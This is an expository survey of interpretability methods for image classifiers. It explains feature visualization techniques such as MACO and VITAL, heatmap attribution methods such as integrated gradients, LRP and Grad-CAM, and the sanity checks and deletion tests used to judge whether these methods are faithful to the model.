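Olah and colleagues also changed the numbers that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones a few pixels long, and the Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each. The search adjusts a list of wave coefficients $z$, and the program draws the image as

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(w\odot z),$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and the weights $w$ are larger for coarse waves. With plain gradient ascent, a coarse wave with weight 10 changes 100 times as much as a fine wave with weight 1 and the same gradient, because the weight enters once when backpropagation computes the step and once more when the program draws the image. Broad shapes therefore develop first. In principle this changes the path of the search and not the location of the maxima, but Olah and colleagues could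 not tell whether it works only by speeding up the search or also steers it towards different images.

The method worked on networks of its time and failed on deeper ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found far more energy in the fine waves than natural photographs have. Their own method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over the photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 categories. The search can change only the phases, which determine where the crests of the waves fall:

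$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}),\qquad r=\text{average magnitude over ImageNet}.$$

Fel and colleagues designed MACO to optimise phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty weight and uses only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures showed something other classifiers could detect. They made pictures for the classes of a residual network, ResNetV2, and gave them to six other networks. These networks recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures, compared with 20% to 64% for the older Fourier method. Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. People who had seen MACO's pictures did better than people who had seen the Fourier ones, and the Fourier group did not do significantly better than people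 who had seen no pictures.

### Image generators

A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a second network can draw. In DGN-AM, a method by Nguyen and others, a generator $G$ turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the search adjusts the code:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\big(a(G(h))-R(h)\big).$$

Like Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverter, the generator learns to reconstruct photographs from a convolutional network's features, but its training also rewards realistic images. A small change to its input code alters many pixels together, so the search can produce a whole candle or volcano instead of scattered pieces.

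Nguyen and colleagues give some evidence that the network under study still influences the pictures a generator produces. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order. The generator had learned from normal photographs, but the pictures it produced for this network had the wrong colours.

In another case, they searched for synthetic images that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no bird. They then took a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly and edited out the bird. The new caption still mentioned a bird. The synthetic images had suggested that the branch was a spurious cue, and the edited photograph confirmed that the network did not need the bird.

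### What a stronger prior costs

All these remedies favour some images over others before the unit's activation comes into it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula for the resulting trade-off. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural photographs and $s(x)$ is the activation, they propose drawing pictures from

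$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

Suppose there were only two images, an ordinary one with probability 0.9 and activation 0, and an odd one with probability 0.1 and activation 3. At $\beta=0$ the odd image appears 10% of the time, at $\beta=0.5$ about 33%, and at $\beta=1$ about 69%. A small $\beta$ gives natural images that may have little to do with the unit, while a large $\beta$ gives images that activate it strongly but hardly ever occur. For each $\beta$, the resulting distribution is the closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all distributions with the same average activation.

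Fel and colleagues measured the same tension between activating a unit strongly and being clear to people when they tested MACO on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Removing the random crops and the noise more than doubled the class score, from 5.05 to 11.7, but made the pictures less like natural ones (FID, a standard measure of that distance, rose from 208 to 325).

A strong prior makes the contents of a picture easier to name, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they came from the network. A generator trained on photographs of dogs may add a nose to a picture because dogs have noses, whether or not the unit responds to them. Even MACO's weaker prior could hide something relevant, because it holds every picture to the wave strengths of natural images. Fel and colleagues accept that showing a spurious feature may require different strengths.

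Zhou and colleagues implemented their formula with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and pushed each step towards higher activation. For 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, their pictures and MACO's reached similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a common subject, and gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may still favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model, which the clarity ratings do not test.

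### How VITAL works

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. This discourages noise and endless repetition, because real photographs do not produce the activations that these patterns cause.

VITAL first collects reference images. For an output class, it takes 50 random training photographs with that label. For a unit in a middle layer, it uses the top-activating patches described above. It cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, with at most one from each photograph.

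Next, it runs the references through the network, records their activations at several layers, and compares them with the activations of the synthetic image, one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has only four positions. In one reference its sorted activations are 0, 2, 3 and 7, and in another 0, 4, 5 and 9. Averaging them rank by rank gives 0, 3, 4 and 8. If the synthetic image has activations 4, 1, 9 and 2, its smallest value, 1, gets the smallest target, 0, and so on up to the largest, so the targets in the original order are 4, 0, 8 and 3. The loss for $n$ positions is

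$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(z_i-z_i^r)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is an activation of the synthetic image and $z_i^r$ its target. Here it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. VITAL adds up this sort-matching loss over channels and layers and changes the pixels to lower it, with small penalties on total variation and pixel size.

If the synthetic image is full of dogs' eyes, a channel that responds to eyes will have high activations at many positions. In the references it has high activations at only a few, so most of the targets are low, and matching them tends to remove the extra eyes. But each target is assigned to whichever position currently has the same rank, so the sorting itself does not determine where the eyes should be. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements such as ambulances, and they attribute the lost local detail and unrealistic structure in a picture of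 a Persian cat to the matching.

For units in middle layers, VITAL multiplies every activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method that passes a unit's activation back through the layers. The reference images for a unit that detects ears may contain a lot of grass. If a grass channel has an activation of 8 but a relevance score of 0 for the ear unit, the product is 0, and the matching does not put grass into the picture.

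Görgün and colleagues normally leave this weighting out when they visualise output classes. The label selects the references, and the matching takes place in earlier layers, so the final weights for the class don't affect the picture. If someone changed those weights to make the network rely on different channels for "dog", VITAL would still produce the same picture of a dog. When Görgün and colleagues did use relevance scores for a mushroom class, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained. They describe the choice as a trade-off between a picture people can understand and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

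### The comparison on five networks

Görgün and colleagues made pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with three convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt) and two vision transformers (ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, which use patches 16 and 32 pixels wide). They checked whether each network assigned its own pictures to the intended classes, and also ran the pictures through CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

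| Network | Own network: MACO | Own network: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

DeepInversion is an older method that also uses statistics of activations. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 recognised 100% of the pictures it made from them, but CLIP recognised only 29.9% and 10.0%, respectively. VITAL's pictures are clearly much easier to recognise. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised them more often than real photographs. A picture can therefore score very well on this test by being typical of its class, whatever the network relies on.

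A more direct test, on 90 middle-layer units in ResNet50, compared the synthetic pictures for each unit with the 50 real images that activated it most. The chance that a random synthetic picture activated the unit more than a random one of these real images was 56% for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. VITAL, which copies the distribution of real activations, did better than the other two methods, which aim for high activation.

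In the main user study, 58 people scored pictures from 1 to 5. Given the name of a class, they gave VITAL's pictures about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as they gave the other methods' pictures. The difference was similar when they judged how well pictures for middle-layer units matched real patches that activate them, but VITAL is built to imitate such patches, so the second task favours it. The most convincing results come from a task where people described a picture in their own words without being told its class. A text model measured how close their answers were to the correct label, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

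Another 42 people did the task with partly covered photographs that Fel and colleagues had used.

| Picture shown | Class units: correct | Class units: confidence (of 3) | Middle-layer units: correct | Middle-layer units: confidence (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | not applicable | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
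| Fourier | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |

The differences here are much smaller. The test included only four class units and nine middle-layer units. People answered about 90% of the questions correctly even with the Fourier pictures, which had not helped people significantly in the study by Fel and colleagues, so many of the questions may have been easy without any picture.

### Are the reference images another prior?

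Görgün and colleagues object to image generators because viewers cannot tell which parts of an image come from the generator and which from the network. VITAL has no generator, but its reference images also add information about what photographs contain. Zhou and colleagues list both VITAL and MACO among the methods susceptible to regularisation artefacts.

Görgün and colleagues tested how the choice of references affects the results. When they used photographs from the test set instead of the training set, CLIP's accuracy for ResNet50 fell only from 66.6% to 61.6%. The method also worked on CIFAR-10, a different collection with ten classes. When they mixed 5, 10 and 20 photographs from other classes into the references, CLIP's accuracy dropped to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, still well above its accuracy for the other methods. When they used random photographs unrelated to the class or the unit,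 the pictures no longer made sense.

This shows that VITAL does not depend on particular photographs, or even on a perfectly clean set. However, the decline with mixed references confirms that the references shape the picture, so the worry about the prior remains. For example, if 50 reference X-rays of pneumonia all had the same hospital tag, VITAL's picture for "pneumonia" could include the tag even if the model did not use it to decide. Relevance weighting should remove the tag in this case, but only if the relevance scores are faithful.

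### Layers, and units with several meanings

Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article by Olah and colleagues, describes pictures of successive layers in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. They show edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. VITAL suggests a similar progression in ResNet50, where matching only the early layers reproduces colours and textures, and matching deeper ones adds shapes. In the last hidden layer, the three channels most relevant to "zebra" produced pictures of stripes and fur. Relevant channels for "pineapple" produced groups of fruit, which Görgün and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show pineapples in groups.

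However, a single picture can be misleading about what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then made several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of these pictures had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. The real photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The added term can also create details of its own, such as unrelated eyes, so the pictures had to be checked against real photographs.

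Other units respond to things with no obvious connection. One in GoogLeNet responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Görgün and colleagues found similar channels in ResNet50 by sorting 1,000 patches into clusters and making a picture for each cluster. One responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and racing cars. Activation maximisation tends to mix such subjects in one picture or show only one of them. When a unit like this is active, we cannot tell from its pictures which subject is in the photograph.

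Olah and colleagues concluded that single units may not be the right parts to study, and recent work often uses combinations of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. *SALVE* (2025) makes pictures of such features by activation maximisation, with the same penalties and random transformations as before, and Zhou and colleagues also applied their method to such features. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies the units that contribute to a prediction, then uses MACO to maximise their summed activation. Only the selection of units links the picture to the decision, so the picture can be no more faithful to the decision than that selection is.

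## How do heatmaps mark the important parts of an image, and do they follow the model?

Heatmap methods differ in what they count as importance, and they can disagree completely even about a function with a single input:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$, setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, but moving $x$ slightly, to 1.9 or 2.1, would not change it. A method that measures the effect of small changes therefore gives $x$ no importance, while a method that measures the effect of removing $x$ attributes the whole output to it.

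### The input gradient

The simplest heatmap is the gradient of the class score $S$ with respect to the pixels:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) credits these maps to Simonyan and others in 2013. The program computes the gradient once, for a real photograph, and displays it as a picture. Activation maximisation instead follows the same kind of gradient to change an image. If the score were $3x_1-2x_2$, the gradient would be 3 and −2 for every image. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of very small changes to the image.

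For the function above, the gradient at $x=2$ is 0. Researchers call this saturation. A real network can also saturate, when a photograph contains so much evidence for a class that a little more or less makes no difference. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, a common variant, doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

Gradient maps also look noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of $N$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $g_i$ added:

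$$E_{\text{sg}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+g_i).$$

SmoothGrad helps somewhat with saturation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies of $x=2$ fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives almost 0. The result therefore depends on the noise level, which is not a property of the network.

### Integrated gradients

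Integrated gradients deals with saturation by following the score along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar x$, which stands for the absence of any features, to the photograph:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar x)\int_0^1\nabla S(x_t)\,dt,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,\bar x+t\,x.$$

Here $x_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, and $\nabla S(x_t)$ is the gradient of the score at that point. With a baseline of 0, the path for our function runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole drop in output when $x$ goes to 0. For an image, the pixel scores always add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline.

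The result depends on the baseline. If the path starts at 1 instead of 0, it stays on the flat part of the function and $x$ gets a score of 0. A black image is a common baseline for photographs, but it makes $x-\bar x$ zero for every black pixel. If a network recognised black cats by their black fur, integrated gradients with this baseline would still give the blackest parts of the fur a score of 0.

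### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that VITAL uses to weight activations, divides up the output score as relevance, $R$, one layer at a time. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(k)}=\sum_j R_j^{(k+1)},$$

so the scores of the pixels add up to the output. A neuron $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij}$, each an input multiplied by its weight, to get $z_j$. Bach and colleagues use two formulas to divide the neuron's relevance among its inputs:

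$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j(\alpha\,p_{ij}-\beta\,n_{ij})\,R_j.$$

In the second formula, $p_{ij}$ is input $i$'s share of the neuron's positive contributions, and $n_{ij}$ is its share of the negative ones. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1, for a total of 2. With a very small $\epsilon$, the first formula gives them 12 and −4. The second, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, gives them 16 and −8. Both pairs add up to 8, so we can't use conservation alone to decide which is right. A method that put all the relevance on one corner pixel would also conserve it.

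*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports a result by Ancona that, in a ReLU network without constant terms, LRP's $\epsilon$ formula gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input. The formula therefore has the same problem with saturation. In our function at $x=2$, the ReLU outputs 0, so it receives no relevance to pass on to $x$, and the constant 1 receives all of it.

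### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution, which runs a network backwards from a chosen output to the pixels. Because max pooling discards exact positions, the method records where each maximum was when the photograph went through the network, and returns the value to that position. It can therefore restore both 0 0 9 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 9 0 0 from their shared pooled output, 0 9 0. However, the recorded positions are information about the photograph that the later layers never received.

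Deconvolution also treats ReLUs differently than ordinary backpropagation does. Let $y$ be a ReLU's input in the forward pass, and $R$ the value that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on only if $y$ is positive. Deconvolution passes it on only if $R$ is positive, and guided backpropagation only if both are.

| ReLU's input $y$ | Arriving value $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
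|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing negative values hides any input that supports a class by weakening the evidence against it. At $x=0$, the gradient of our function is 1, because raising $x$ shrinks the ReLU's output, which the function subtracts. But the value passed back to the ReLU is −1, which guided backpropagation and deconvolution both replace with 0, so $x$ gets a score of 0.

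Guided backpropagation became popular because its pictures are clean and show recognisable objects. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the model's top class and for other classes chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class. The maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, although the reasons for "tabby" should look different from the reasons for an unrelated class.

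Nie and colleagues then proved that guided backpropagation can reconstruct the photograph from a network that has learned nothing. Their network has one convolutional layer with random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer with random weights. When the number of filters is large, the map for any class $k$ is

$$s_k^{\text{GBP}}(x)\approx x,$$

where $x$ is the input image. To see why, take a patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0. A random filter responds to it only if the filter's first weight is positive, while its second weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average of all the filters that respond is therefore positive in the first place and close to zero in the second, which is the patch again, up to scale. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters using positive weights only, so they reinforce each other. The gradient uses positive and negative weights alike,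 the filters cancel, and the result is noise.

The reconstruction needs fewer filters when the filters are smaller. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most around a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Deconvolution produces noise in the same network, but adding max pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation. The filter has usually responded at the position of a maximum, so the recorded positions supply the selection that deconvolution otherwise lacks. The match is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvolution's pictures.

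The result extends to deeper networks with random weights, but not directly to trained ones, whose weights are no longer random and independent. For trained networks, the main evidence is the experiment in which the maps hardly changed with the class.

### Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) works with the last convolutional layer, whose channels still have the rough layout of the image. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, describes how it averages each channel over all positions, looks up the weight that the class gives to each average, and adds up the channels with these weights. This works only for networks that compute their class scores in this way. Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients instead, so it suits many more networks. If $B^{(v)}$ is channel $v$, the map is

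$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v\alpha_vB^{(v)}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_v$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel $v$, averaged over all positions. The grid is coarse, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, and a program enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, even though later layers may use only part of the channel. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at both the top and bottom of the image, and the next layer multiplies the top by 1 and the bottom by 0. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both places a score of 2 even though the bottom has no effect on the output.

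Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this in a full-sized network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024; extended abstract presented at IJCAI 2025). They took a version of VGG16 whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels of 14 by 14 positions, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of these channels to the next layer. The remaining five rows have wide receptive fields that extend down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

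After training on ImageNet, the network's first answer was still correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the cut-off area. For one set they joined pieces of two real photographs, and for the other they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another.

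They treated the heatmap and its lower part as vectors, and divided the length of the lower part by the length of the whole. The resulting score is not a share of the total heat. A faithful map should score 0%, and a perfectly even map would score 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated pictures, while six related methods averaged between 18.5% and 55.8%. Grad-CAM therefore favours the upper part, but it still puts a good deal of heat in the lower part, which should have none.

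The theorem in the same work concerns a simpler network before training, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer whose lower half has zero weights. If the network has $V>20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{GC}_{ij}]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|_2.$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter, $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights, and the channels measure $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The right side is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the disconnected half. This result is weaker than it may seem, because with random weights the sum inside Grad-CAM is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU makes the average positive by keeping only the positive cases. The theorem shows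 that Grad-CAM does not exclude disconnected areas, but only the experiment shows that the problem remains after training.

HiResCAM, which multiplies each position by its own gradient instead of an average, was the only method in the comparison that scored 0%. In the example with two positions, it gives 4 and 0. In the VGG network, however, it makes the opposite mistake. It gives all nine disconnected rows a score of zero, and these rows cover 61% of the photograph when the program enlarges the map. Much of that area can still affect the output through the receptive fields of the upper rows.

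### Occlusion, from classifiers to detectors

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures the change in the output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the importance of a part $S_j$ as

$$e_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

where $x\setminus S_j$ is the image with that part altered. For our function at $x=2$, replacing $x$ by 0 gives an importance of 1 − 0 = 1. Replacing it by 1 gives 0, so occlusion, like integrated gradients, depends on what stands for "absent".

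Of the methods here, this one is closest to the definition of a decision cue because it intervenes on the image. It can still miss a cue that appears twice. If one visible wheel is enough for a network to recognise a bicycle, covering either wheel alone changes nothing, and both get a score of 0. RISE reduces this problem by covering many regions at once. It applies hundreds of random masks to the image and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible.

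A detector needs a further step because it outputs a changing list of boxes instead of a fixed list of class scores. D-RISE, an extension of RISE by Petsiuk and others, starts from one box the user wants to explain, such as one around a pedestrian. It runs the detector on each masked image and scores each new box against the original by multiplying three numbers: the overlap of the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities, and the detector's confidence that the new box contains an object. A new box with an overlap of 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.36. The highest score in each masked image becomes the weight of that mask, and the heatmap is the sum of the weighted masks.

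D-RISE doesn't need access to the detector's weights. But its score can fall because the box moved, the class changed or the confidence dropped, and the heatmap doesn't show which.

### Do the maps change when the network does?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In the weight test, they took Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

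| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also failed the weight test. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. This may be because the formula multiplies by $x-\bar x$, which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training, makes pictures very similar to some of these heatmaps. A neat outline of the object is therefore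 weak evidence that a heatmap follows the model.

Several researchers have objected to the tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier reply that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs of the scores. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a different task, in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. The maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

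This is hard to reconcile with the idea that guided backpropagation only reconstructs the image. A likely explanation is that a network trained to name the digit has filters that respond less to the shape, so less of the shape appears in the map. If so, guided backpropagation may reflect what the layers retain without showing how the output uses it, which would also explain why its maps hardly change from class to class.

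Binder and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the use of these tests for ranking methods. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that outputs random numbers would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

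Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the lake relevant. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising a layer may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. In a test that replaced parts of the image with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, which roughly reverses the ranking from tests with random weights.

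A map could produce this last result even if it had nothing to do with the class. In a photograph with one main object, a map that simply traces strong edges will mark much of the object, and blurring the object lowers the score.

None of these replies is a defence of methods whose maps are independent of the model. The tests are useful for rejecting such methods, provided the task is one where the map should change, but passing them is not enough to show that a map is accurate. Grad-CAM passes and still marks areas that cannot affect the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to detectors, and the same caution is needed there.

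### Deletion tests

A deletion test changes the image instead of the network. It removes the pixels with the highest heatmap scores first, runs the network after each step and plots the class score. If the heatmap is faithful, the class score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from an image with no detail and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes these two curves as the standard benchmarks for heatmaps.

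A photograph with thousands of black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score may mean that the deletion removed a cue, or that the network responds unpredictably to strange images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows cases in which deleting random pixels, blurring them or replacing them with the average colour made a ResNet and a vision transformer give predictions that no longer matched the picture.

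*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, found that heatmaps did well on the insertion test but worse than chance on the deletion test. For 200 photographs of leaves, the area under the deletion curve, where lower scores are better, was 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.340 for a variant, Grad-CAM++, but 0.225 for random deletion. The study's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. But random deletion also scatters holes over the whole leaf, and a network trained to recognise spots might respond to the holes themselves. The deletion curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

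One remedy is to fill the holes more carefully. The ROAD test blends each deleted pixel with its surroundings and compares two orders of deletion. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, write its score as

$$\frac1{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big(f(x_{\text{least},k})-f(x_{\text{most},k})\big),$$

where $x_{\text{most},k}$ is the image without the fraction $k$ of pixels that the map scores highest, $x_{\text{least},k}$ is the image without the same fraction of lowest-scoring pixels, and $K$ contains the fractions 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Both images have equally many altered pixels, which cancels some of the damage that any deletion does. The test uses only the order of the pixels, though, so a map with one sharp peak and a nearly flat map can get the same score.

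Another remedy is to retrain the network, as in the "remove and retrain" test by Hooker and others. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a fall in accuracy means that the deletion removed useful information.

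However, the test no longer measures what the original network used. Suppose that both the lung and a hospital tag indicate pneumonia in a set of X-rays, and the original network uses only the tag. A faithful heatmap marks the tag. A new network trained on the X-rays with the tag deleted learns to use the lung and is just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad result. The shape of a hole may also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole still indicates a dog.

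Some other popular tests are easier to fool. "Average drop" keeps only what the heatmap marks and measures how far the model's score falls, so a map that marks everything gets a perfect result. Domeniconi and colleagues tried deliberately useless maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. A map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well as maps from real methods on average drop and on a combined score designed to prevent this. ROAD correctly gave it a low score.

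### Comparisons with a known answer

Many evaluations use outlines of objects as the correct answer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, compares 13 methods on eight networks, partly by measuring how much of the heat falls on the object. Such tests favour heatmaps that match what people expect. If a network detects tumours from a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray, as Domeniconi and colleagues imagine, a faithful heatmap would mark the cross and miss the tumour.

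Artificial images give more control. Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were equally common for all six classes, so a network could not use them to tell the classes apart. The four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap, and average drop agreed with these heatmaps less than any other test did. Even here, the correct heatmap is only approximately known. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and filling in the middle of an empty circle would change its class, but the correct heatmap excludes the middle because it is background.

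The FunnyBirds dataset contains drawings of birds with separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails, and a program can redraw a bird without one of them. The resulting drop in the network's class score is the correct importance of that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the deletions don't produce unfamiliar images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. They calculate the correct importance with the same formula as occlusion, so the calculation would also miss a cue that appears twice.

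*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) is the most revealing recent comparison for spurious cues, because it trains networks that differ in whether a cue is useful. Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to some. In the first training set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had the watermark. In the second, half of each had it. The third had no watermarks.

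Accuracy here means AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The network trained on the first set reached 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. It therefore relied on the watermark. The network trained on the second set stayed close to 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

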